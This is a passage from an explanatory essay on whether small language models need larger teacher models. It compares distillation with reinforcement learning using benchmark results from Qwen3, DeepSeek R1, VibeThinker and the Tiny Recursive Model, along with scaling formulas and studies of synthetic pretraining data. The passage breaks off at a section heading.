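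The Qwen team's comparison favours a teacher more strongly. For its smaller models, the team uses a procedure called strong-to-weak distillation. The student first trains on answers written by larger Qwen3 models and then goes through on-policy distillation, with a teacher of 32 billion or 235 billion parameters. To test this second stage, the team took an 8-billion-parameter model that had finished the first stage and continued its training in two ways. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives these results:

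| | Before | After reinforcement learning | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0% | 67.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8% | 55.5% | 65.5% |
| MATH-500 | 92.4% | 94.8% | 97.0% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 42.0% | 52.9% | 60.3% |
| GPU hours for this stage | | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Both versions had already learned from larger models, so this experiment can't show what an 8-billion-parameter model would achieve without a larger model's help. The tenfold saving in GPU hours also leaves out the hours used to train the teachers.

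In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how little a teacher has to provide. They collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, had R1 solve each one once, and trained Qwen2.5-32B on the solutions. They compared this student with three models that other teams had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning on 8,000 to 57,000 problems. The student scored 61.2% on the 2024 AIME, while the other three scored 50.6%, 41.9% and 27.3%.

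Those three models started from the same base, and the choice of training method and problems changed their scores by as much as 23 points. DeepSeek's own run on this base scored 47.0%, which is within their range, so a better method could have raised it. Distillation also improves with effort, since training on DeepSeek's 800,000 samples brought the same base to 72.6%.

A later paper, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reports that reinforcement learning beat distillation on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The mathematics tests it used were mostly easier than AIME.

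### What the traces teach

Training on only 920 solutions had a surprisingly large effect, even though about 134 of them ended in a wrong answer because Hu and colleagues did not remove R1's mistakes. A set this small cannot contain much mathematics that was new to the base model. The base model probably already contained most of the knowledge it needed, and training on the traces changed how it used that knowledge.

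The student's writing supports this explanation. The best of the three reinforcement learning models, DAPO-32B, usually set out a plan and followed it step by step, as the base model did. The distilled student expressed doubt, went back over its work and tried other approaches, often using words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". When Hu and colleagues stopped it from writing these words, its accuracy fell but stayed comparable, so it had learned more than just to use them.

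A few mathematicians could in principle write 920 long solutions themselves in far less time than it takes to build R1, but people seldom write down their false starts. DeepSeek similarly says that human solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that a model needs to learn.

*Scale or Reason?* tested more directly whether the written steps help. The teacher, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, answered every question twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off, and each student learned from one set of answers. On mathematics questions without multiple-choice options, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 66.3% when trained on the answers with reasoning and 45.0% when trained on those without. The smallest student, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 22.4% and 17.7%, and it did worse with the reasoning when all the training questions were mathematical. The steps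 help, as the theory of labelled steps predicts, but a very small student gains little from them.

Long reasoning also increases the computation a student needs to answer a question. On the 2024 AIME, Hu and colleagues' distilled model wrote about 14,000 tokens per answer, compared with about 7,900 for DAPO-32B and 1,100 for the base model. Part of its advantage may therefore come from using more computation on each problem. In *Scale or Reason?*, the reasoning traces were 5 to 20 times as long as ordinary answers, and training a larger student on the ordinary answers usually worked as well or better for the same training compute.

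### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more consistent at things it could already sometimes do. If it only improves consistency, a small model would need another source of new abilities, such as a teacher.

Pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, can help test this. With one attempt per problem, it measures how reliable a model is, and with hundreds it comes closer to measuring which problems the model can solve at all. Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each in 5% of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves problem A in 90% of attempts but problem B in 0.1%, because training has favoured the methods that work on A. Pass@1 has risen from 5% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves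 both, while the trained model solves A but has a 23% chance of solving B, so pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 61%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that the base model's reasoning capacity limits current reinforcement learning, and that distillation can go beyond this limit. One experiment compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained by reinforcement learning and a version distilled by DeepSeek. The distilled model's pass@k is well above the base model's at every k tested. The paper takes this as a sign that the student has learned new reasoning patterns from its teacher.

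The Qwen team found something similar with its 8-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on the 2024 AIME by almost 13 points but left pass@64 at 90.0%. On-policy distillation raised pass@64 to 93.3%. On the 2025 contest, pass@64 stayed at 83.3% with reinforcement learning and rose to 86.7% with distillation. But each contest has only 30 problems, so each increase in pass@64 amounts to one more solved problem.

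Hu and colleagues' measurements are less favourable to the idea of a fixed limit. They report pass@8 for the AIME and for the February 2025 contest of HMMT, another demanding high-school competition:

| Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@8 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.8% | 46.9% | 1.9% | 10.0% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo's model | 27.3% | 48.7% | 5.4% | 9.3% |
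| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 41.9% | 65.9% | 20.9% | 38.3% |
| DAPO-32B | 50.6% | 71.3% | 13.8% | 28.3% |
| Distilled from 920 traces | 61.2% | 82.7% | 34.6% | 65.0% |

SimpleRL-Zoo's model improved when given one attempt per problem but hardly at all when given eight, which fits the argument that training only improves consistency. Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO-32B, however, solved many problems in eight attempts that the base model did not. The base model might catch up with several hundred attempts, so these figures don't settle the dispute, but they show that two reinforcement learning methods applied to the same base model can produce very different eight-attempt results.

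Pass@k is also an imperfect test of ability. If a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, it will almost certainly fail in 256, so reinforcement learning that makes it succeed half the time will look like it created a new ability. With unlimited attempts, however, every kind of training would count as an improvement in consistency, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. Lucky guesses can also make pass@256 overstate a base model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so 256 random guesses include the right one about 23% of the time.

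The length of training may matter too. Hu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning barely increased the use of words, such as "alternatively", that the base model rarely wrote. In R1-Zero, "wait" was almost absent from early answers, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common only after step 8,000. If other behaviours take as long to develop, shorter runs would end before they appeared. R1-Zero is also a much larger model, so a small one might not develop the same way.

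If reinforcement learning can't go beyond the base model, though, the same limit applies to the teacher. R1-Zero's abilities would already have been present in its base model, which would have learned them by predicting web pages and books. DeepSeek comes close to this view when it writes that models have "substantial potential for complex reasoning" after this first stage of training. On this view, the discovery happened in that first stage, and a small model lacks the right text to learn from. A larger model is one possible source of such text.

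### Whether the base models already had a teacher

A model that trains by reinforcement learning alone may still have learned from other models earlier, through the text in its first stage of training. DeepSeek trained the base model behind R1-Zero only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text. But it noticed that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and says that its model may have learned from them indirectly. The teacher in DeepSeek's experiment may therefore have learned from other models too.

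The Qwen team deliberately used its earlier models to generate trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions with answers, and code for the first stage of Qwen3's training. It also used a smaller model to help train a larger one. The team started the reasoning training of its largest Qwen3 model, which has 235 billion parameters, with solutions generated by QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model.

*SimpleRL-Zoo* found that Qwen2.5 base models follow instructions well and reflect on their own answers before any reinforcement learning, and warns that results with them may not hold for other models. The DeepSeek model that scored 47.0% and all three models that Hu and colleagues compared with their student were built on Qwen2.5. If Qwen2.5 had picked up reasoning from other models' text, these results overstate what a small model can learn without a teacher.

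DeepSeek ran the Qwen2-Math-7B experiment to deal with this problem. Qwen2-Math-7B came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, so it could not have trained on a reasoning model's traces. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can improve its reasoning without copying a reasoning model. It doesn't rule out every kind of help from larger models, because the base model could still have trained on ordinary worked solutions by earlier models.

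### Counting the teacher's cost

Training a student on R1's traces takes little compute. For a model with 32 billion parameters, two or three passes over 4.3 billion tokens take about 2 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of what its first stage of training took. Producing the teacher took far more. DeepSeek reports 101,000 GPU hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for the training samples and 41,000 for R1 itself. The total, excluding the base model, is 147,000 hours, or about $294,000.

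DeepSeek doesn't give the cost of the 32-billion-parameter model's reinforcement learning. But that model made about as many attempts as R1-Zero and needed nearly as much computation per token, so the run probably cost a similar amount unless its answers were much shorter. If DeepSeek had wanted only this one student, training R1 first and distilling from it might have cost more than training the student directly. But distillation produced a much better student, and DeepSeek also got R1 and five other distilled models. This agrees with Busbridge and colleagues' finding that distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists or has other uses.

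The development of R1 also suggests that the large model may not have to come first. DeepSeek says it first experimented on a model with about 30 billion parameters, and that the promising results gave it the confidence to train the large one. The smaller model helped show that the method worked, although the larger one reached the highest scores.

These experiments support the view that large models are needed in the economic sense, since a developer who already has a strong teacher can usually get a better small model with less computation, given the same base model and the methods of 2025. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model learned to reason about as well without a larger teacher's traces as with them, so a model of that size can learn without them. At 7 billion parameters, Qwen2-Math improved a good deal through reinforcement learning but still performed much worse than the distilled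 models. The experiments don't show whether its size, its base model or the training method limited it.

None of the comparisons gave the small model the teacher's compute budget in addition to its own. For DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model, this would have required up to 147,000 additional GPU hours, which is more than R1-Zero's entire reinforcement learning run used.

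## Experiments on how large or strong the teacher must be

If discovering a capability takes a large model, we would expect larger and stronger teachers to produce better students. The claim does not strictly require this, since a small model that had learned a skill from a large one could pass it on. But Dean's remark that developers need the frontier model before they can make a good small one suggests that a weaker teacher would not be enough. Several studies have tested this by changing the teacher while keeping the student the same.

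### Apple's formula

Busbridge and colleagues ran two main sets of experiments. In one, six teachers with 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters each taught students of many sizes. In the other, they kept the students fixed and varied the teachers' size and amount of training text to separate the effects of the two. A teacher's size and training affected the student only by changing how well the teacher itself predicted text (its loss), so a small teacher that had trained for longer was as useful as a large one with the same loss.

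The formula they fitted to the results is

student loss = T + h × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

Here T is the teacher's loss, N is the student's number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the student trains on. The other letters in the bracket are positive constants. The bracket shrinks as the student grows or sees more text, so a large enough student with enough text ends up with the same loss as its teacher. The factor h reflects how hard the teacher is to copy:

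h = T^(−c) × (1 + (T / (d × U))^(1/f))^(−g × f)

U is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training, and c, d, f and g are further positive constants. As the teacher improves, T falls, which helps the student, and h rises, which hurts it. Beyond some point the harm can outweigh the benefit, and a better teacher then produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap, and it appeared in the experiments as well as in the formula.

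The formula's predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses, including for stronger models than those used to fit it. But its second term can't be negative, so it can't account for the students that overtook their teachers.

Whether distillation is worthwhile depends on how much of the teacher's computation the developer has to supply. Suppose a student with 1 billion parameters trains on 100 billion tokens, and its teacher has 7 billion parameters and trained on 140 billion tokens. By the usual estimates, training the student takes 6 × 10^20 operations. The teacher must also process those 100 billion tokens to supply its probabilities, which takes another 1.4 × 10^21. Training the teacher took 5.9 × 10^21. With the combined 7.9 × 10^21 operations, the developer could have trained the student without a teacher on about 1.3 trillion tokens, 13 times as many.

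Because of these compute requirements, Busbridge and colleagues advise against training a teacher for just one student. If the teacher already exists, the developer needs extra compute only for its predictions, so in this example distillation only has to beat ordinary training on 333 billion tokens. Even if the teacher required no compute at all, distillation would lose its advantage given enough text, because ordinary training would then find the best solution that the student's size allows, while distillation finds it only with the ideal teacher.

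For predicting text, a teacher is a substitute for more data and computation, so a developer needs one in practice if they can't get enough of either. The smallest students are the least likely to need a teacher, because they need the least computation to do as well alone, although people who say that small models need large ones usually have these students in mind. A teacher also doesn't have to be much larger than its student. When the computing budget has to cover both the teacher's training and its predictions, the best size for the teacher grows with the budget only until it is slightly larger than the student, because a larger teacher's predictions take too much computation.

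### Twenty-four teachers for one student

In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) used a broader set of tests than loss on web text. They trained 24 teachers, one for each combination of four model sizes and six amounts of training text. Each taught a 1.7-billion-parameter student, which trained on 50 billion tokens. Lu and Liu tried six weights for the teacher's part of the mixed loss and reported the best one for each teacher and type of test.

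Without a teacher, the student averaged 40.1% on 15 tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning. The table shows the relative change in this average with each teacher, so a gain of 4.3% is about 1.7 percentage points.

| Teacher's training tokens | 0.7B teacher | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | −0.5% | −0.4% | −0.8% | +0.9% |
| 30 billion | +1.3% | +1.4% | +2.6% | +4.3% |
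| 50 billion | +0.7% | +1.5% | +3.4% | +3.2% |
| 80 billion | +0.9% | +1.8% | +3.6% | +3.9% |
| 100 billion | +0.7% | +1.9% | +3.3% | +3.2% |
| 300 billion | +1.5% | +4.3% | +3.5% | +2.8% |

Two teachers tied for the best result. One was the same size as the student but was trained on six times as much text. The other had 8 billion parameters but was trained on only 30 billion tokens, fewer than the student. The strongest teacher, with 8 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, produced a gain of only 2.8%. Lu and Liu conclude that a teacher's compatibility with the student matters more than its absolute scale.

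A teacher that was both smaller than the student and trained on less text (0.7 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens) still produced a gain of 1.3%, but this is one of the least secure figures in the table. The gain is about half a percentage point, and two ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 50 billion tokens from different random starting points differed by 0.2 points. Choosing the best of six weights also favours the distilled students, since the baseline had no such choice. The same teacher made the student slightly worse at predicting text, both from the student's training collection and from 11 others. The 0.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 300 billion tokens is better evidence that weak teachers can help, because it improved all three measures.

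The gains look even smaller when compared with ordinary training. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained without a teacher on 80 billion tokens scored 41.9%, about the same as the best distilled student. The same-size teacher that trained on 300 billion tokens scored 43.2%, higher than its student. A developer who had already trained that teacher and wanted only one model of that size would have done better to keep the teacher.

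The larger teacher also produced the same gain with less than half the training compute. Training the 8-billion-parameter teacher on 30 billion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10^21 operations, while training the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher on 300 billion tokens takes about 3.1 × 10^21. This fits the idea that large models learn faster, and that the advantage of a large teacher is reaching the same result with less compute.

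Like Busbridge and colleagues, Lu and Liu found that the teacher's loss predicted the student's improvement on held-out text from the collection used in training, regardless of the teacher's size, at least when the teacher's part of the mixed loss had a high weight. This did not hold on other text or on the 15 tests, where a smaller teacher that had seen more text often helped more than a larger one with a lower loss. Lu and Liu also found that relying on the teacher alone was generally worse than mixing in the ordinary text loss, whereas Busbridge and colleagues saw little difference. Weak teachers worked best with a low weight, because training on the text can then correct their mistakes.

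Even a teacher of the same size as the student, trained on the same amount of text, improved the student by 1.5% on the 15 tests. This may be because two models with different random starting points learn slightly different things and the student combines them. An experiment in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. Training on text written by an identical model improved a single small model, but averaging the predictions of many models trained this way worked no better than averaging those of many ordinary models, as one would expect if the student had only been gaining what a second model had learned.

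In further runs, Lu and Liu varied the student's size and trained every model on 50 billion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter student gained 3.1% from a teacher of its own size and 1.8% from one less than half its size. A developer's largest model can therefore also benefit from a teacher, which helps to explain how a staircase like Karpathy's could continue.

### When a strong teacher is too hard to follow

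All of these students learned from a teacher's probabilities for ordinary text. Reasoning traces pass on a difficult skill more directly, but very small students can have trouble learning from a strong teacher's traces. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, call this the small model learnability gap.

They trained ten students on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. One comparison was between long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, and short solutions from an ordinary model of the same size. Another was between solutions from teachers with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. The scores below are averages over five mathematics tests for students from the Qwen2.5 family:

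| Student | Long traces | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters learned more from the short solutions, and those with 7 billion or more learned more from the long ones. Llama students showed the same reversal between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The evidence about teacher size is weaker. The smaller teacher was clearly better only for the 0.5-billion-parameter student. At 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, the difference was less than one point. The 3-billion-parameter student's smaller teacher was a copy of itself, so the student did about as well when trained on its own correct solutions as on those of a model 24 times its size.

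The gap seems to depend on more than the student's size. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had much less trouble with long traces than a general model of the same size, and Li and colleagues suspect that small students lack the background knowledge to follow a strong teacher's reasoning. The amount of training probably also matters. DeepSeek's smallest student, also with 1.5 billion parameters, learned a good deal from long traces, but it trained on about 800,000 samples.

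A mixture can also help. The 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.9 when one-fifth of its training solutions were long and the rest short, better than with either kind alone. It scored 45.8 when one-fifth came from the large teacher and the rest from the small one. So the student could benefit from the strong teacher's solutions, as long as most of its material was easier. However, *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that even a little long-trace data makes small students much worse.

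On-policy distillation should make a teacher easier to follow, because the student writes the answers and the teacher only scores them. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, examined how useful those scores are for students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. They had the student finish the same partial answer many times and recorded how often each possible next token led to a correct answer. They used these rates to calculate the ideal change to the student's probabilities at that point, and compared it with the change the teacher's scores would produce.

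Armandpour and colleagues compared guidance from outside teachers with 4 billion to 14 billion parameters with guidance from the student itself when a correct solution was added to its input. The outside teachers gave better guidance only for the larger student, and only on a reading test, not on a broad test of knowledge. The larger student also got much better guidance from a summary of the solution than from the full version, while the smaller one did slightly better with every step written out. Armandpour and colleagues propose that a teacher's signal is useful only if the student can make sense of it. They didn't train any students in this experiment, so it is unclear how much these differences would affect final scores.

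Their mathematics also shows a limit on what any teacher can do this way, because the size of each correction is proportional to the probability that the student already gives the token. If the student gives the right next step a probability of one in ten thousand, a high probability from the teacher barely changes it. On-policy distillation therefore shares a weakness with reinforcement learning, since both work best on steps that the student already sometimes takes. This may be one reason the Qwen team first trains its small models on answers written by larger ones.

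### Does a larger model write better training text?

Karpathy's staircase depends on synthetic text, and the best-known early example is Phi, a series of small models that Microsoft began in 2023. They were trained on text that resembled textbooks, much of it written by leading models. Tramel (2026), an NVIDIA researcher, recounts the results in the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*. Phi-1 had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 7 billion tokens, yet it solved 50.6% of the problems in the programming test HumanEval, rivalling models ten times its size. Phi-4, released in 2024 with 14 billion parameters, used about 400 billion synthetic tokens and beat GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics.

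The method was hard to extend because someone had to list everything a model should know. Tramel notes that Microsoft went back to mixing in ordinary web text. In most later work, a model instead rewrites existing web pages, keeping the facts but changing the wording and structure. This is closer to what Karpathy described, and it lets researchers directly test how large the rewriting model must be.

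Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, a study of more than 1,000 models. They had Llama 3 models with 3 billion, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same pages with the same instructions, then trained about 200 models with 1 billion parameters each on web text mixed with various amounts of the rewritten text. Text from the 8-billion-parameter model was consistently better for training than text from the 3-billion-parameter model. Text from the 70-billion-parameter model was no better than text from the 8-billion-parameter model, and it was consistently worse when the instructions asked for clear, encyclopedia-like prose.

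Other groups found even lower limits on the useful size of the model that writes the text. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), text quality improved as this model grew from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters, but hardly at all from 3 billion to 8 billion. A model's benchmark scores did not predict how good its text was for training. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated over a trillion tokens for *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* and found no benefit from using models with more than 1 billion parameters. The format of the text mattered more, and tables, mathematics problems, lists of questions and tutorials worked best.

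Tramel's explanation is that the model rewriting the text only has to reformat it, which is much easier than reasoning. The facts and most of the thinking come from the people who wrote the original pages. If so, cleaning up the internet in the way Karpathy had in mind requires a model that can follow instructions, but not a frontier model. Kim and colleagues found that their own 300-million-parameter models could not follow instructions reliably. The small models that did the rewriting in these tests may also have learned to follow instructions from larger models, since Karpathy says almost any small model in use has learned from a larger one.

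Kim and colleagues asked whether their gains from training on rewritten text were just distillation from a stronger model. They trained a 300-million-parameter student on 200 million tokens of web text plus 32 versions of each page rewritten by an 8-billion-parameter model. The rewriting had the same effect as having 1.48 times as much original text, and inserting explanations between passages raised this to 1.80 times. A student five times as large gained more from the same rewriting model. This suggests the gains weren't just distillation, because a benefit that depended on the rewriting model being stronger should shrink as the student catches up. They also cite an experiment in which an 8-billion-parameter model got better at a factual task by training on its own rewrites.

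### Learning from text the model wrote itself

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, using no outside language model to write new text. They found pairs of related documents in a fixed collection and trained a model to write the second document of a pair when given the first. They used this model to generate a large amount of new text, then trained a 3-billion-parameter model from scratch on the old and new text together, using up to a trillion tokens.

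For comparison, the researchers trained one model by repeating the original collection and another on 20 times as much distinct text. With equal computation, the model that used its own synthetic text consistently beat the one trained on repeated text. It also achieved a significant fraction of the improvement from 20 times as much real text. When generating synthetic documents, the model tended to write something new around a document's central idea rather than just paraphrase it.

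A model trained only on a collection of text can improve by training on text it writes itself, even though that text adds no information the collection didn't contain. This works because ordinary training doesn't extract everything in the collection. It teaches a model how words follow one another within a document but largely misses the connections between documents. Writing one document from another makes those connections explicit, so the next round of training can learn them. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford thesis that includes this work, presents the method as a way to reduce dependence on human text without distilling from an existing assistant model. The work shows that a model with 3 billion parameters can get part of the benefit of synthetic text without a larger teacher.

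### Broad improvement and hard skills

Nearly all the evidence that a teacher can be small comes from tests of general text prediction or of basic knowledge and reading. The gains are a few percent, on abilities the student was already acquiring without a teacher. A student that scores 40% without a teacher and 42% with one has not gained a new capability. Kang and colleagues judged the models that wrote the training text by loss alone, which may barely reflect a rare skill.

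The teacher's strength matters more in experiments that measure harder skills. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 6.6 points higher with the 72-billion-parameter teacher than with the 3-billion-parameter one, and the 32-billion-parameter student gained 13.7 points from long traces. Rewriting web pages also can't supply much of a skill that the pages hardly contain. Tramel describes an experiment that used either ordinary text or a mixture with 20% worked reasoning in the first stage of training an 8-billion-parameter model. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on the mixture solved 32.4% of the problems in a programming test, compared with 13.2% for the other. The worked reasoning has to come from a person or from a model that can do more than reformat text.

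Even these results don't show that the teacher has to be large. QwQ-32B-Preview was the same size as the student that gained most from its traces, so its advantage came from its training and not from extra parameters. The studies here all start with teachers that can already do what they teach, so they don't test whether a large model is needed to discover a skill. An experiment that did would take a skill that no small model yet has, train teachers of several sizes until each one acquires it, and compare how much training each one needed.

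## Small models built without a larger teacher, and what they relied on

The history of AI can partly stand in for that experiment if it includes a small system that was the first of any kind to reach a capability and had no help from a larger model. Older programs that play Go and chess are better evidence than two recent candidates, VibeThinker (a pair of small language models) and the Tiny Recursive Model (a puzzle solver).

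### VibeThinker and its teachers

Sina Weibo, the company behind the Chinese social network Weibo, released VibeThinker-3B in June 2026. It has 3 billion parameters. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, compare it with much larger models, using scores that those models' developers or public leaderboards reported:

| | Parameters | AIME 2026 | Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | GPQA Diamond |
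|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 95.8 | 85.5 | 86.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 85.0 | 87.6 |

The AIME scores are too close to rank these models. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) warns that the same model's score on this contest can vary by up to 15 points between random seeds. Xu and colleagues averaged 64 attempts at each problem, which removes most of that noise. But the contest took place months before the release, so the filters that removed test problems from the training data could have missed its solutions.

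The model's results on recent contests from LeetCode, a programming practice site, are better evidence. Xu and colleagues tested it on 32 problems from contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026, with four attempts at each. It passed 123 of 128 attempts, one fewer than Google's Gemini 3 Flash and one more than OpenAI's GPT-5.2. This strongly supports the part of Karpathy's claim that says large models aren't needed to run a capability, at least for problems with checkable answers.

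VibeThinker-3B provides little evidence about whether small models can discover capabilities on their own, because it was trained on the output of teacher models. Its developers started with problems that had trusted answers or working tests and rewrote them into many new ones. The new problems had no answer key, so "strong teacher models" attempted each one several times, and the developers used the most common answer as the label. The teachers also wrote several full reasoning traces for each problem in mathematics, programming and science. The developers discarded traces with wrong answers or failed tests and trained the small model on the rest. They then trained it again on traces of at least 5,000 tokens for problems that the earlier VibeThinker-1.5B usually failed.

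Reinforcement learning came next, first on mathematics, then on programming and science. The method gives most weight to problems that the model solves about half the time. If p is the share of correct attempts, the weight is

w = exp(−γ × [p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))])

where γ sets how strongly the method favours such problems. With γ at 5, a problem that the model solves in half its attempts gets a weight of 1, and one that it solves in 95% of attempts gets 0.08. Before each stage, the developers removed problems that it always or never solved. The teachers' traces matter here too, since they determine how many hard problems the model can sometimes solve when this stage begins.

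In a later stage, the model learned from correct solutions that specialised versions of itself had written. A final stage trained it to follow instructions.

Xu and colleagues don't name the outside teachers or give their sizes. The teachers were probably much larger, because the best of the other models in their comparison with up to 4 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 84.0 on AIME 2026. It is also unclear how much the teachers contributed. In *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, Sebastian Raschka notes that the developers didn't publish experiments that remove one stage at a time, or the total computing time.

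The extra training that produced the earlier model, VibeThinker-1.5B, also began with distillation, on data that came mostly from public collections. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Tiny Model, Big Logic* that the model scored 80.3 on AIME 2024, while its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, scored 6.7. The original DeepSeek-R1, which has over 400 times as many parameters, scored 79.8. The extra training cost about $7,800, compared with $294,000 for R1, but the $7,800 doesn't include the cost of producing the distillation data.

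The base model had learned from a larger model even before that. Qwen's developers say they used a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model, Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, to write some of the training text for the Qwen2.5-Math models. VibeThinker-1.5B therefore had help from larger models at two points, only one of which appears in its paper's account of the training. Qwen2-Math-7B, the base for DeepSeek's run without a reasoning teacher, is a cleaner but much weaker case.

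VibeThinker-3B can also use extra computation to improve its accuracy. With claim-level reliability assessment, the model writes 32 solutions to a problem, picks out five key claims from each, and tries to refute them. A solution's weight is the share of its claims that survive, raised to the fifth power. If one claim is refuted, the weight falls from 1 to 0.8^5, or about 0.33. The final answer is the one with the highest total weight across the solutions. This method raised the AIME 2026 score from 94.3 to 97.1, but writing 32 solutions takes about 32 times as much computation as writing one, which offsets much of the saving from using a small model.

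### Does reasoning take less room than knowledge?

Xu and colleagues explain their results with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They propose that verifiable reasoning consists of searching, satisfying constraints, correcting errors and combining steps. These procedures compress into a small "reasoning core" because the same few apply to many problems. They argue that broad knowledge doesn't compress this way, because covering many separate facts and unusual situations takes many parameters. This is close to Karpathy's idea of a small cognitive core that looks up its facts.

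Their main evidence is that VibeThinker-3B trails the large models by 12 to 17 points on GPQA Diamond but roughly matches them on AIME. Other results in the same report make this less convincing. Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus scores 81.9 on GPQA Diamond, almost the same as DeepSeek V3.2 with 671 billion. Qwen3.5-4B, only slightly larger than VibeThinker-3B, scores 76.2, six points higher than VibeThinker. VibeThinker's low score may therefore be due as much to its training, which concentrated on mathematics and programming, as to its size. GPQA questions also require reasoning as well as knowledge, so the test can't cleanly separate the two.

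Comparing the two VibeThinker models doesn't settle whether knowledge takes many more parameters than reasoning either. If it does, doubling the parameters should have helped mainly with knowledge. Between the 1.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter models, the score on GPQA, which relies more on knowledge, rose from 46.7 to 70.2, but the score on the 2025 HMMT mathematics contest rose even more, from 50.4 to 89.3. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the developers also changed the base model and improved the training. Testing it would require models of several sizes with identical training.

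The measurements of bits stored per parameter give the part about knowledge better support. The part about reasoning has one strong example, VibeThinker-3B itself, which shows that 3 billion parameters are enough to hold the procedures for contest problems. Even if the hypothesis is entirely right, it concerns only what a small network can hold and doesn't address what it could have found without teachers.

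### Seven million parameters and no teacher

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which was trained without a language model as a teacher to solve Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI puzzles. An ARC-AGI task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, in which the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has two tries to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid with every cell correct. The tasks require no language and almost no knowledge of the world.

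TRM uses one network with two layers, over and over. It keeps the puzzle x, its current answer y, and a scratchpad z of numbers that it uses for intermediate work:

1. The network updates z six times, each time from x, y and the previous z.
2. It then updates the answer y once, from y and z.
3. It goes through steps 1 and 2 three times, which makes one improvement step of 21 passes.
4. It takes up to 16 improvement steps. In training, the program compares the answer with the correct one after each of them.

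A full run therefore makes 336 passes through the same two layers. For ARC-AGI, the program also makes 1,000 variants of each puzzle by rotating, reflecting, shifting and recolouring it. It solves them all, reverses the changes and takes the most common answer. In total, TRM uses its few parameters hundreds of thousands of times on one puzzle.

Trained on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles, the two-layer network solved 87.4% of the test puzzles, while a four-layer version with more parameters but about the same amount of computation solved 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks memorise such a small training set instead of learning how to solve the puzzles.

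TRM, which has 7 million parameters, scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. It beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (37.0% and 4.9%) and DeepSeek-R1 (15.8% and 1.3%), but xAI's Grok 4 had already scored 66.7% and 16.0%, so TRM was not the first to do this well. The language models in the comparison solved none of the Sudoku or maze puzzles, but ordinary search programs had been solving Sudoku and finding shortest paths for decades, so TRM didn't discover those skills either.

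### What TRM learned from

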